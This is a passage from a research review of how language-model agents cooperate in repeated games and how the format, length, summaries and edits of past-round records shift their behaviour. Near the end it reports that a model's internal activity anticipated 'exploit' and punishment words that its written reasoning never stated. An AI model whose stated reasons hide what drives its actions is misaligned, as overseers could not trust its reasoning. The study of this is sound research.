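Results are mixed in the public-goods game, which has no roles. When one agent saw two rounds and the other two saw 80, the agent with the short history contributed far more than the others for GPT-OSS-20B (37.7% against 5.0%) and Mistral (70.6% against 48.8%). The gap was 5 percentage points for Gemma and 1 for Llama-4-Scout, and Llama-3.3-70B always or almost always contributed.

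Liu and colleagues also describe distrust as contagious, with each additional long-history agent lowering the group's contributions. Mistral's results fit this description, as its groups contributed 76.3% of the time with no long-history agents, 61.8% with one, 56.0% with two and 50.8% with three. Llama-4-Scout is an exception, because its contribution rate rose from 82.6% with none to 88.7% with one and 90.1% with two. It then fell to 45.8% with three, though the runs with three varied widely.

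### Invented cooperation in a record of fixed length

A record of 80 rounds makes the prompt longer and also contains more defections. To find out which of these matters, Liu and colleagues kept the record at 80 rounds in the trust game but replaced all but the most recent rounds with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. The last column of the table gives the earlier result for agents that saw two real rounds and nothing else.

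| Model | 80 real | 40 invented, 40 real | 70 invented, 10 real | 78 invented, 2 real | 2 real only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.5 | 10.6 | 46.0 | 84.0 | 51.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4 | 13.5 | 26.4 | 36.3 | 28.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.9 | 31.6 | 65.8 | 97.4 | 50.8 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 2.2 | 11.6 | 70.8 | 87.9 | 45.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8 | 28.5 | 32.7 | 45.4 | 37.8 |

In this test, replacing some of the 80 rounds with other rounds raised Llama-3.3-70B from 6.9% to 97.4%, so the length of the prompt cannot be the whole cause.

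All five models cooperated more when the record held 78 invented rounds of mutual cooperation and two real rounds than when it held the two real rounds alone, so the invented rounds did more than remove earlier defections from view. Seventy-eight rounds of mutual cooperation are strong evidence that the partner is trustworthy, and an agent that reciprocates should respond to them. The invented rounds also hid later defections. With only two real rounds in the record, a defection drops out after two more rounds, and an invented round of cooperation takes its place. The result therefore does not show that the models give too much weight to old defections. A neutral control would fill the same space with text that gives no information about the partner.

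Forty invented rounds had little effect on Gemma, and Mistral cooperated less when shown them than when shown none. At least half of the record was cooperative in this condition, so these models did not simply cooperate in proportion to the cooperation they were shown. The 40 real rounds were the most recent, and recent rounds may influence the models more.

The researchers repeated the test in the traveler's dilemma with a second type of invented record, which contained both full cooperation and full defection in proportions based on the real moves. With two real rounds, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 41.8% of the time after the purely cooperative record and 3.1% after the mixed one. The figures for Mistral were 52.4% and 28.8%. The two Llama models almost always cooperated after either record. The differences for GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral support the view that the content of the record matters.

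Gemma's results in this game are too erratic to support strong conclusions. It cooperated 82.3% of the time when the record held 78 real rounds and two invented ones, compared with 35.3% when all 80 were real. Two old rounds out of 80 should have little effect. The difference may be chance, since there were only three runs and they varied widely. Alternatively, if the invented rounds were already in the record at round one, the agents would have seen an example of cooperation before their first move, which ordinary agents did not.

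### With and without written reasoning

In another test, Liu and colleagues told the agents to output only their move. At a history length of 80, 17 of the 28 model-game pairs cooperated more without written reasoning, seven cooperated equally often and four cooperated less. The largest difference was for Llama-3.3-70B in the trust game, which cooperated 100.0% of the time without written reasoning and 6.9% with it. Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning amplifies the memory curse. For each model, they illustrate this with the game in which reasoning reduced cooperation most, which leaves out the cases where reasoning increased it. For example, Gemma contributed in 53.0% of public-goods rounds with reasoning and in none without it.

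Some of the models that weren't harmed by long histories in this test were probably ignoring the record. Without reasoning, Gemma cooperated in almost every round of the prisoner's dilemma and the traveler's dilemma, and in almost no rounds of the other two games, whether it was shown five past rounds or 80. An agent that makes the same choice whatever the record shows can't be harmed by a longer one, but it also can't reciprocate or forgive.

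A written chain of thought is not necessary for the decline either. When told to give only a move, GPT-OSS-120B still fell from 90.6% at length 2 to 1.6% at length 80 in the trust game, and GPT-OSS-20B fell from 96.8% to 25.3% in the prisoner's dilemma. However, OpenAI trained both models to reason before answering, so they may have reasoned despite the instruction.

The no-reasoning results at history length 3 look wrong. In the public-goods game, Gemma contributed 0.0% of the time at length 2, 79.2% at length 3 and 0.0% at length 5. Llama-3.3-70B's figures in the trust game at the same lengths are 100.0%, 60.9% and 100.0%. Several other model-game pairs also change sharply at length 3, often to about the level they reached with reasoning. The most likely explanation is that the models did reason in those runs. The comparison between lengths 2 and 80 doesn't depend on the length-3 results.

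### Words about the future

Liu and colleagues also counted words in the agents' written reasoning. As the history length rose from 2 to 80 rounds, cooperative words such as "trust", "mutual" and "sustain" became rarer, while defensive words such as "betray", "risk" and "punish" stayed about as frequent. For GPT-OSS-20B, cooperative words fell from 35.6 to 15.3 per thousand and defensive words from 14.4 to 12.9. They conclude that long histories weaken the intention to cooperate rather than increase suspicion.

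A second count compared forward-looking terms, such as "future" and "long-term", with terms about risk and past patterns. At length 80, forward-looking terms made up 50% of the matches in pairs that kept cooperating and 34% in pairs whose cooperation declined.

These counts are weak evidence about causes, because once cooperation in a match has broken down, the agent has less of it to write about. The list of forward-looking terms includes "maintain cooperat" and "continue cooperat", which an agent would naturally use only when there is cooperation to continue. Comparing the models' reasoning about an identical record would remove this problem.

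Some of the models that cooperate steadily mention defection in up to about 90% of their reasoning. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that past defections push these models toward defecting, but they cooperate anyway. But in a match where everyone has always cooperated, the record contains no defections. The models may just be considering defection as an option.

### Training a model to look ahead

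To test whether forward-looking reasoning causes cooperation, Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on examples of it. The examples came from reasoning that six models had written during the public-goods game. Llama-3.3-70B scored 12,000 samples for how forward-looking and coherent they were and how closely they referred to the record. After further filtering, 1,751 examples remained. The researchers trained the model with LoRA, which adds a small set of weights and trains only those, leaving the original weights unchanged.

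In games where the model was shown 80 past rounds, cooperation rose from 85.3% to 100.0% in the prisoner's dilemma, from 50.3% to 99.9% in the public-goods game, from 16.6% to 95.9% in the traveler's dilemma, and from 34.8% to 100.0% in the trust game. The model's scores on general tests of mathematics, knowledge and programming changed little.

Of the forward-looking reasoning, 98% ended in a decision to cooperate, so the researchers in effect trained the model to cooperate as well as to look ahead, although they did not select examples by their final move. The traveler's dilemma gives some evidence that the model learned more than to choose a particular label, because the cooperative option is A3 there but was A0 in the training examples. The model could still have learned a general preference for cooperating without getting any better at thinking about the future.

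The results at short history lengths fit a general preference for cooperation. In the trust game, training raised cooperation at length 2 from 37.8% to 92.1%. Untrained Mistral's cooperation had fallen only 3 points between lengths 2 and 80, so training had little decline to prevent, yet it increased cooperation at every length. Training a second copy on cooperative decisions with little forward-looking reasoning would help to distinguish a general preference from an effect of that reasoning. Matches against an opponent that always defects would test whether the trained model still protects itself, because it never faces defection in self-play with 100% cooperation.

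### Copying the record

Much of the same behavior could have a simpler cause, which is that language models tend to repeat what is already in the prompt. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) describes a frequency bias in simpler choice problems, where a model picks the action that appears most often in its history even though another action in that history has led to higher rewards. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found a similar tendency in small models that issue commands to software. After a command had failed, the same command was often the most likely next output, although it had never been the most likely before.

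In a repeated game, an agent that repeats the moves in its record would defect because the record is full of defections, without judging its partner. A longer history contains more copies of the same move. One of GPT-OSS-20B's last pieces of reasoning, from round 500 of a public-goods match with 80 rounds in view, fits this well. It consisted only of the previous line of the record, in which all three players had defected, followed by another defection.

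The invented rounds show both players cooperating, so an agent would cooperate more whether it was copying its own past moves or reciprocating its partner's. A record in which the agent always cooperated and its partner always defected would separate the two explanations, because an agent that copies itself would cooperate and one that reciprocates would defect. Copying can't be the whole explanation for every model, since Llama 2 returned to cooperation when its full record contained mostly defections.

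### People who saw up to four rounds

Liu and colleagues compare their results with an experiment on people. *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports on 368 students in Beijing who played a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. To control what the students could remember, the researchers put them in groups of eight and changed partners at random and anonymously after every round. Before each choice, a student saw what the two partners had done in their last zero to four meetings, depending on the session.

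Students' cooperation fell to about 10% without a record and settled above 50% with one. Over the last 70 rounds, students who saw two past meetings cooperated the most, at about 60%, significantly more than those who saw none or four.

The students' choices suggest that a longer record made mutual cooperation more stable but made it harder to recover from mutual defection. Students who saw a longer run of cooperation were less likely to break it. When the record showed only mutual defection, students who saw one past meeting returned to cooperation more often than those who saw two or more.

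Ma and colleagues describe the behavior of students who mostly matched their partner with the formula

P(C) = (n/L)^(αL) × (1 − σ^L),

where *L* is the history length and *n* the number of times the partner cooperated in the meetings shown. The researchers chose α ≈ 0.10 and σ ≈ 0.30 to fit the cooperation rates in the experiment. If the partner always cooperated, the formula gives a 70% chance of cooperating at length 1, 91% at length 2 and 99% at length 4. If the partner cooperated half of the time, the chance falls from 80% at length 2 to 76% at length 4. A longer record thus helps pairs with a clean history and hurts those with a mixed one.

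The same trade-off could explain why some models in the self-play experiment cooperated steadily at every record length while cooperation collapsed in others. Otherwise the student and self-play experiments are only loosely similar. The longest record in the student experiment was four meetings, and GPT-OSS-120B still cooperated almost perfectly in the trust game at that length. A record of four meetings is also unlikely to overwhelm people, although Liu and colleagues write that people with a long memory become overwhelmed by past noise and hold grudges.

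In theory, a longer record does not have to reduce cooperation. An agent that sees 80 rounds could ignore the oldest 78 and play as it would with two. It could also use the older rounds to tell a single lapse from a habit. *Cooperation in Society*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, summarizes theoretical work in which strategies that respond to several of a partner's past moves can stabilize cooperation. The models that cooperated less when shown more rounds had the information such strategies need, and were told there was a 99% chance of another round.

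## Transcripts, tables, summaries and edited records

Experimenters can change an agent's record in ways other than showing it fewer rounds. Suppose the agent and another player both cooperate in rounds one and two, the other player defects in round three, the agent retaliates in round four, and both cooperate in round five. If we list the agent's move first, the outcomes are CC, CC, CD, DC and CC. The table shows four ways an experimenter could change this record.

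| Change | What the agent reads | What it can no longer tell |
|---|---|---|
| Shortening to two rounds | DC, CC | That its own defection was a reply |
| Reformatting | All five rounds, as sentences instead of a table | Nothing |
| Summarizing | Each player cooperated in four of five rounds | Who defected first |
| Falsifying round three | CC, CC, CC, DC, CC | That the other player ever defected |

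The falsified record makes the agent's retaliation look unprovoked, which could change its next move. For example, when Pal and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4 two past rounds, it cooperated after a round in which only it had defected (DC) only if the other player alone had defected in the round before (CD).

An experimenter could delete round three instead of rewriting it, but the record may still reveal what happened in that round. If the record still includes total scores, the other player has 14 points, while the four remaining rounds account for only 9. The 5-point difference shows that the other player exploited the agent in the deleted round.

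### Eight records of one traffic game

Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, had 18 copies of GPT-4o choose routes through a small road network for 40 rounds. Each driver received 400 points per round and paid for the trip out of them. In the first version of the game, drivers chose between two routes, each with one segment that cost a fixed 210 points and another that cost each driver 10 points times the number of drivers on it. If nine drivers took each route, everyone paid 300 and kept 100. No driver could gain by switching, so this split is an equilibrium, and it is also best for the group.

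In the second version, a free link let drivers combine the two segments that had no fixed cost. Even with all 18 drivers on it, each of these segments cost 180 points, so taking the link saved at least 30 points whatever the others did. But if everyone took it, each driver paid 360 points and kept 40. This is Braess's paradox, in which a new road leaves every driver worse off. Taking the link resembles defection in a prisoner's dilemma. Since the prompt announced the number of rounds, the only equilibrium is for everyone to take it in every round.

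The researchers varied the record in three ways, which gave eight combinations:

- The agent saw either the full chat, including its own earlier replies, or a summary that listed the results of all past rounds in one message.
- The record gave either the agent's payoffs or its regret, which is the difference between what it earned and what the best route would have earned, given the other drivers' choices.
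- The record covered either the agent's own choices or also the number of drivers on each route.

For example, if 13 drivers take one route in the first version and 5 take the other, a driver on the crowded route earns 60 points. If that driver had switched, they would have been the sixth on the other route and earned 130, so the regret is 70.

The next table gives the average number of drivers, out of 18, who took the link in the second version.

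| Content of the record | Full chat | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs, everyone's choices | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| Payoffs, own choices only | 8.3 | 15.9 |
| Regret, everyone's choices | 9.9 | 17.4 |
| Regret, own choices only | 17.5 | 17.7 |

In every comparison, the agents came closer to the equilibrium, in which all 18 take the link, when the record was switched to a summary, to regret, or to only the agent's own choices. In an earlier laboratory experiment with the same game, an average of 14.8 of 18 people took the link.

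With summaries, the agents played closer to equilibrium, but this did not make them more cooperative. In the version with the link, summaries generally lowered their earnings because more of them took the link. In the version without the link, where the equilibrium is also best for the group, they earned much more with summaries.

Goodyear and colleagues examined the reasoning of one agent per condition in the last round. The agent given a full chat, payoffs and everyone's choices avoided the link because the road leading to it had been crowded. The full-chat agents that avoided the link may therefore not have been trying to spare the others.

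### Why the summaries made play steadier

In the version without the link, each route carries 50% of the drivers at equilibrium. The less crowded route carried about 40% when the agents saw summaries and about 15% when they saw full chats, so with full chats about 15 of the 18 drivers typically took the same route. Average regret was four to five times lower with summaries. Agents also changed routes less often with summaries in both versions, and when they saw only their own choices. Showing agents their regret reduced switching in the version with the link but not consistently in the other.

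Goodyear and colleagues suggest that seeing the full chat history led agents to react only to the latest round. When identical agents all leave the road that was crowded last time, they crowd the other one. One agent with the full history switched roads even though it had predicted that many drivers would do the same.

Both kinds of record contained every past round, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of shortening a history. The main difference was that the summaries left out the agent's own replies, including its reasoning. Agents with access to their earlier reasoning switched more, although that access could have made play steadier by letting them follow through on a plan. The replies also made the prompt longer and separated the results from one another, so it is unclear which of these changes mattered. A third version, with the replies collected below a compact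 list of results, would help to separate their effects.

*State Design Matters* (2026) similarly reports that summaries of past steps improved language models' performance in sequential decision problems. But a better score in a task with a single decision-maker does not imply more cooperation, as the traffic game illustrates.

The results for regret and for own choices may not carry over to the prisoner's dilemma. Regret compares an agent's options while holding everyone else's choices fixed, so it cannot show what the players would gain by changing together. If mutual cooperation pays each player 3, mutual defection pays each player 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0, an agent's regret would be 2 after mutual cooperation and 0 after mutual defection. A record of regrets would therefore make mutual cooperation look like a mistake, even though it pays both players more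 than mutual defection.

Leaving out the other player's moves would have less effect in a two-player game if the record included payoffs. An agent that cooperated and received 0 points can infer that the other player defected. In the traffic game, even the fuller record gave only the number of drivers on each route. Agents could not identify which drivers had taken the link, so they could not reciprocate with them individually.

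### Tables and sentences in the prisoner's dilemma

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested reformatting more directly in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*. They had DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.2 each play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against a copy of itself, with 30 matches per condition. The prompt stated the number of rounds and named the moves "Cooperate" and "Defect".

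In one format, a record of two rounds looks like this:

| Round | You | Other agent | Your payoff | Other agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 5 |

In the other format, the same rounds appear as sentences:

> In round 1, you chose Cooperate and the other agent chose Cooperate. You received 3 points and the other agent received 3. In round 2, you chose Cooperate and the other agent chose Defect. You received 0 points and the other agent received 5.

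Both formats were tested with and without added statistics, such as each player's cooperation rate and total payoff. The statistics never replaced the round-by-round record, so the order of events was always visible.

Separate tests varied the wording of the game and the format of the persona, a short description of the player the agent was supposed to be. The next table gives the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points. An asterisk marks differences that were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

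| Model | Record format | Wording of the game | Persona format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.2* | 19.3* | 75.2* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.7 | 3.3* | 77.7* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.8 | 9.0 | 36.0* |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.0 | 8.8* | 7.7* |

When neither format included statistics, GPT-5.2 cooperated 6.2 percentage points less with a record written in sentences than with a table, or 0.6 fewer cooperative moves per agent in a ten-round match. Its average payoff also fell by 0.10 points a round. Together, the two figures imply that about 8 rounds in 100 changed from mutual cooperation, about half to one-sided defection and half to mutual defection.

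These averages do not show whether GPT-5.2 had become less forgiving, because it might instead have defected first more often or defected more often in the announced last round.

Gemini's difference was more than twice as large, but its matches varied so much that the difference could be due to chance. It cooperated least with the bare table. Sentences raised its cooperation by 9.0 points, statistics by 10.7 and both together by 13.8. With only 30 matches per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of this size.

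Self-play can also hide an effect of format, because there is little for the format to change if both copies always cooperate. Ye and colleagues also had each model play four scripted opponents: tit-for-tat, a random player, a constant cooperator and a constant defector. Adding statistics to the sentences changed Claude's cooperation by 2.3 points in self-play but by an average of 11.4 points against these opponents. The second figure ignores the direction of each change, so chance can inflate it, but chance probably doesn't explain such a large gap. Claude therefore seems more sensitive to the format of its record than the self-play results suggest.

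No record in these matches was longer than nine rounds. Statistics could matter more in a long match, where defections are harder to count. Written-out totals similarly helped Llama 2 in the tests by Fontana and colleagues.

### How the record compares with the rest of the prompt

The persona's format had a much larger effect. All three versions described a strategic player who wants to maximize long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit. GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time when the description was a short paragraph, 97.0% when it was a table, and 23.0% when it was a bulleted list. The paragraph and the list also differed slightly in wording, but this cannot fully explain the drop, because the table used nearly the same phrases as the list.

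Cooperation in self-play was also a poor predictor of play against a scripted opponent. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, an earlier paper on the same experiments, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 more points per round against a constant cooperator when its persona was a table than when it was a paragraph. This equals the difference in payoff between always defecting and always cooperating. With the table, GPT-5.2 thus exploited a constant cooperator but almost always cooperated with its own copy.

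Even the supposedly neutral prompts seem to have produced different results. Describing the moves as cooperating fairly or exploiting the other player raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19.3 percentage points, so it can have cooperated at most 80.7% of the time with the neutral wording in that test. In the persona test, with the same persona and payoffs, it cooperated 98.2% of the time. The paper prints two neutral descriptions of the game that differ in wording and layout, which may explain the gap of at least 17 points. The rest of the prompt can therefore cause a larger difference between two studies that use the same record format than these models showed between record formats.

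### Deleting an opponent's defections

Monoli and colleagues ran 20-round matches against a constant defector and cut some records to the last three or seven rounds. After 14 rounds, the software deleted the opponent's defections from other records and left a control group's records unchanged. Cooperation fell in all four groups, and the researchers conclude that erasing the defections made it fall further.

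The control group does not support that conclusion, because its cooperation fell by 5.36 percentage points without any edit, compared with 5.06 points after the deletion. Half of the agents never saw a record, so an edit could not affect what they read.

| Edit after 14 rounds | All agents | Agents with a record | Agents without a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | −5.36 | −10.02 | −0.69 |
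| Defections deleted | −5.06 | −4.17 | −5.95 |
| Last three rounds kept | −4.37 | −7.04 | −1.69 |
| Last seven rounds kept | −7.04 | −9.23 | −4.86 |

Among agents with a record, cooperation fell 5.85 points less after the deletion than in the control group, a difference of only about 8 of the 144 moves these agents made after the edit. The deletion may have helped a little, but differences of this size can arise by chance. Among agents without a record, cooperation fell 5.26 points more in the deletion group than in the control group, even though there was nothing to delete.

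Among agents with a record, average cooperation fell from 16.8% in the first 14 rounds to 9.2% after the edits. Most of this decline comes from the opening round, when all of them cooperated before they had seen any defection. Without that round, the average for the first 14 rounds is 10.4%, so cooperation hardly changed after the edits.

### Why a constant defector is a weak test

Defecting is the best reply to an opponent that always defects, even for an agent that would forgive a partner that returned to cooperation. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the four models, never cooperated with this opponent in the last six rounds, which the researchers describe as an irreversible lock. It cooperated 29 times in the first 14 rounds of its 48 matches, and 24 of those were opening moves, so it played almost perfectly after the first round.

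The edits also gave the agents no reason to expect cooperation. The shortened records still showed only defections by the opponent, and deleting the defections left no evidence about the opponent. Liu and colleagues went further and used invented rounds of cooperation, which gave the agents a reason to trust their partner.

An agent that sees no record of past rounds does not necessarily play as it would at the start of a normal match. The agents that normally saw a record all cooperated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Agents that never saw a record cooperated only 25% to 42% of the time in each round, including the first, so other parts of the prompt must have made a difference.

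If an agent tried cooperating after the edit, the opponent immediately defected again. Averaging over the last six rounds can obscure such an attempt, so the agent's first move after the edit would be more informative.

Monoli and colleagues also report that agents forgave 8.3% of the time before the edits and 7.1% afterward. They describe this as the response to an opponent's defection, but they calculated it from rounds that followed the agent's own defection. Because the opponent always defected, the figure is P(C|DD), the chance of cooperating after both players defected. P(C|CD), which they list as the chance of cooperating after cooperating, was 59.9% before the edits and 71.4% afterward. These high figures are not evidence of forgiveness either, because about two-thirds of the cooperative moves in the first 14 rounds came from agents without a record, who could not see that the opponent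 had exploited them.

The one-time defector from the study by Akata and colleagues would make a better opponent. GPT-4 kept defecting against it, which could have been either continued retaliation or exploitation. Researchers could delete round one from the record after round six, so that the remaining rounds showed only GPT-4 defecting against a cooperator. If GPT-4 then returned to cooperation, the opponent's defection in round one had probably been causing GPT-4's. If GPT-4 continued to defect, it was more likely exploiting the opponent or copying its own earlier moves.

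### Summaries written by the agent itself

An agent could write its own summary after each round and read that before the next, instead of reading a record that the software compiled. No published experiment appears to have tested this in a repeated social dilemma. Ye and colleagues list summarized memory among the design choices that researchers should vary, but did not test it. The traffic game used summaries, but the software wrote them.

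The closest evidence comes from the reflections in the experiment by Monoli and colleagues, where half of the agents wrote comments on the match that the software included in later prompts. The edits changed only the record of moves, so a reflection could still describe the opponent as a defector after the edits had removed the defections.

Cooperation fell by 8.26 points among agents that wrote reflections and by 2.65 points among those that did not. The researchers conclude that reflections anchor an agent to its earlier judgment. But the gap was already about 5 points in the control group, where the record stayed intact. Compared with that group, deleting the defections lowered cooperation by 1.5 points among agents with reflections and raised it by 2.1 points among those without. Reflections could be preserving what the edit removed, but both differences are well within the range produced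 by chance elsewhere in the experiment.

Among the agents that saw no record, those without reflections cooperated in exactly half of all rounds both before and after the edits. The reported averages imply that cooperation among those with reflections fell from 18.7% to about 12%. Something in their prompts must have changed during the match, and their own earlier comments are a plausible cause. However, writing a reflection also makes a model reason more about its move, so their lower level of cooperation need not come from reading old comments.

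A self-written summary could affect forgiveness in ways that a table of moves does not. An agent might reduce three rounds to the judgment that its partner is untrustworthy, then keep that judgment in its summary after the partner starts cooperating again. It might also note that its own last defection was a test. To separate the effect of reading a summary from the effect of writing one, researchers could have every agent write a summary but show it to only half of them in the next round, while giving all of them the same record of moves.

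## What agents infer about an opponent and say after a breach

The record of past rounds shows that an opponent defected, but not why. The defection may have been an accident, a reaction to something the agent did, or an attempt to exploit it, and each calls for a different response. GPT-4, for example, went back to cooperating after a defection when Akata and colleagues told it that other players sometimes make mistakes. How readily an agent should forgive a defection as a possible mistake depends on how common mistakes are and how trustworthy the opponent seemed beforehand.

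### How many defections to blame on accident

*Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (Mahadew and Shock, 2026) derives a rule for games with execution errors. The rule uses the error rate ε, the chance *p* that the opponent still means to cooperate in any one round, and the number of rounds *h* that the agent considers together. The paper's agent is a program that updates probabilities with Bayes' theorem, not a language model, so the rule is a standard for judging language models rather than a finding about them.

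If the opponent defected in *k* of those *h* rounds, the agent compares two explanations:

- The opponent meant to cooperate every time, and accidents flipped *k* of its moves. Before the agent sees any moves, this intention has probability p^h.
- The opponent meant to defect every time, and accidents flipped the other *h* − *k* moves into cooperation. The agent gives this intention the remaining probability, 1 − p^h.

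The agent blames the defections on accident if the first explanation is more probable, that is, if

p^h × ε^k × (1 − ε)^(h − k) > (1 − p^h) × (1 − ε)^k × ε^(h − k).

Solving for *k* gives the largest number of defections it should excuse:

k* = ½ × [h + ln(p^h / (1 − p^h)) / ln((1 − ε) / ε)], rounded down.

With an error rate of 0.05, a *p* of 0.98 and five rounds, p^h is 0.904, the first logarithm is 2.24 and the second is 2.94. The formula gives 2.88, so the agent excuses two defections.

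The agent excuses a defection in a single round only if *p* exceeds 1 − ε, which is 0.95 here. An opponent with a *p* of 0.98 meets this condition. In 1,000 rounds, it would defect by accident about 49 times and on purpose about 19 times, so any one defection has a 72% chance of being an accident.

The five-round version overestimates the chance that defections were accidents, because it leaves out an opponent that meant only some of them. If the opponent's intention in each round is independent of the others, the chance that both defections were accidents is about 52%. Comparing only the two explanations above gives 99%. The formula does worst when accidents are rare. At an error rate of 0.1%, it still classifies two defections in five rounds as accidents, because the only alternative it includes is an opponent that tried to defect five times and failed three times. With independent intentions,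 the chance that both were accidents is about 0.2%.

Mahadew and Shock report that allowing for mixed intentions lowers the limit by at most one defection, but the table behind this claim starts from a limit of one in cases where their formula gives two.

People also seem to do well when they tolerate some defection. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which accidents changed some of the intended moves. When cooperation could be an equilibrium, the successful strategies did not retaliate for a first defection.

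### When both players make the inference

Mahadew and Shock had two copies of their agent play each other for 5,000 rounds, 30 times at each error rate. The agents knew the error rate, learned *p* from the opponent's moves and planned five rounds ahead. The table shows how often both agents' actual moves were cooperative. The last column gives the highest rate possible if both agents always intend to cooperate, since errors turn some of those moves into defections.

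| Error rate | Learned *p* | Neutral starting beliefs | Agents start out expecting reciprocity | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.954 | 80% | 87% | 90% |
| 10% | 0.907 | 60% | 80% | 81% |
| 15% | 0.761 | 25% | 71% | 72% |

With neutral starting beliefs, cooperation collapses between error rates of 10% and 15%. Several accidents in a row can convince one agent that the other has turned hostile, so it defects on purpose. The other agent correctly infers that this defection was deliberate and retaliates. Both agents now have evidence of real hostility, which lowers *p*, so they excuse fewer later accidents.

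Mahadew and Shock present the collapse as a limit on what mutual inference can achieve, but their own check with different starting beliefs suggests that those beliefs can determine whether cooperation survives a run of accidental errors. Agents that began by expecting reciprocity cooperated almost as often as the errors allowed, even at an error rate of 15%.

Against tit-for-tat, the agent's cooperation declined gradually instead of collapsing. Because tit-for-tat ignores motives, it never concludes that the agent has become an enemy.

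### Reading a model's beliefs while it reasons

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, tested what a language model infers from the record of past rounds. The Columbia University study used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a fairly small open-weight model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model played 250 prisoner's dilemma games of 30 rounds each, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. It played 50 games against each of five opponents: a constant cooperator, a constant defector, a random player, tit-for-tat and grim trigger. The prompt gave the chance of another round as 70% and listed the last ten rounds of the record, but it did not describe the opponent's strategy.

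The researchers split the model's reasoning into sentences. After each sentence, they cut off the text and asked a multiple-choice question about which of the five strategies the opponent was using. They recorded the probability the model gave to each answer letter instead of letting it write an answer. They measured its leaning toward cooperation or defection in the same way, which gave them two curves for every round, one for its belief about the opponent and one for its own move.

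The table compares the model before it starts reasoning and after the last sentence of its reasoning. The best move is to cooperate with tit-for-tat, to cooperate with grim trigger until the first defection, and to defect in all other cases.

| Opponent | Names the right strategy: before | After | Probability of the best move: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant cooperator | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
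| Constant defector | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Grim trigger | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

Reasoning helped agents against every opponent except tit-for-tat, against which it halved their chance of choosing the best move. Liu and colleagues also found that some models cooperated more when told to leave out their reasoning.

### Taking tit-for-tat for a constant defector

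Tirapongprasert and colleagues attribute the failure to the model increasingly mistaking tit-for-tat for a constant defector as mutual defections fill the record. Its average belief that the opponent was playing tit-for-tat fell from 0.56 in the first ten rounds to 0.43 in the last ten, while its probability of defecting rose from 0.55 to 0.73. Tit-for-tat answers each defection with another, so the next ten-round record looks even more like that of a constant defector.

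In one game, midway through its reasoning in round ten, the model was almost certain that its opponent was playing tit-for-tat. It then reconsidered its own defection in round three, and within about eight sentences it no longer believed the opponent was playing tit-for-tat and was leaning toward defection.

A model can misidentify its opponent's strategy without making a mistake in reasoning. Suppose the model cooperates in round 1 and defects from then on. Tit-for-tat cooperates in rounds 1 and 2 and defects afterward. In round 13, the ten-round record covers rounds 3 to 12, which are all mutual defection. A constant defector or grim trigger would leave the same record. Tirapongprasert and colleagues acknowledge that the shortened record can make opponents indistinguishable.

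The model could have tested whether its opponent was playing tit-for-tat by cooperating once. Against a constant defector, this would lose 1 point. Tit-for-tat would respond by cooperating in the next round, which would identify it and let the two rebuild cooperation. With a 70% chance of another round, that is worth about 3.6 points more than defecting for good, so the test is worthwhile if the chance of facing tit-for-tat is above about 22%. An agent that considered tit-for-tat, grim trigger and constant defection equally likely would put that chance at 33%. Failing to experiment is therefore harder to excuse than failing to identify the opponent.

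Misidentifying the opponent also can't explain the whole result. Reasoning barely changed the model's accuracy at identifying tit-for-tat, which was 49% before and 51% after, yet its cooperation with tit-for-tat fell by half. Before reasoning, its probability of cooperating was 66% to 73% against tit-for-tat, the random player and both constant players. Afterward, it cooperated 35% of the time with tit-for-tat and 6% to 17% of the time with the other three. Reasoning made the model more likely to defect against all four opponents, which is the right choice against most of them.

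Tirapongprasert and colleagues report that in 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds that ended with a wrong identification, the model had the right answer at some earlier point. In the round-ten example, its reasoning did lead it away from the right answer. But long reasoning would often pass through the right answer by chance, since across all rounds against tit-for-tat the model already had it about half the time before it began to reason, and its beliefs could swing widely from sentence to sentence.

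One method translates a model's internal activity into the words it is inclined to produce. In one round against tit-for-tat, "exploit" appeared among these words 605 tokens before the model wrote it. Words about punishment appeared in 70% of the segments of reasoning against tit-for-tat, compared with 56% against a constant defector. In most of the rounds where such words appeared internally, the model never wrote any of them, so its written reasons do not fully explain why it defected.

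### From belief to move

The model's belief about its opponent usually settled before its move did, and changes in belief predicted later changes in the move better than the reverse. But the record of past rounds could have caused both. After ten mutual defections, a model might say that its opponent always defects and, separately, defect again. One way to test whether the belief affects the move is to give a model the right belief and see whether it plays better.

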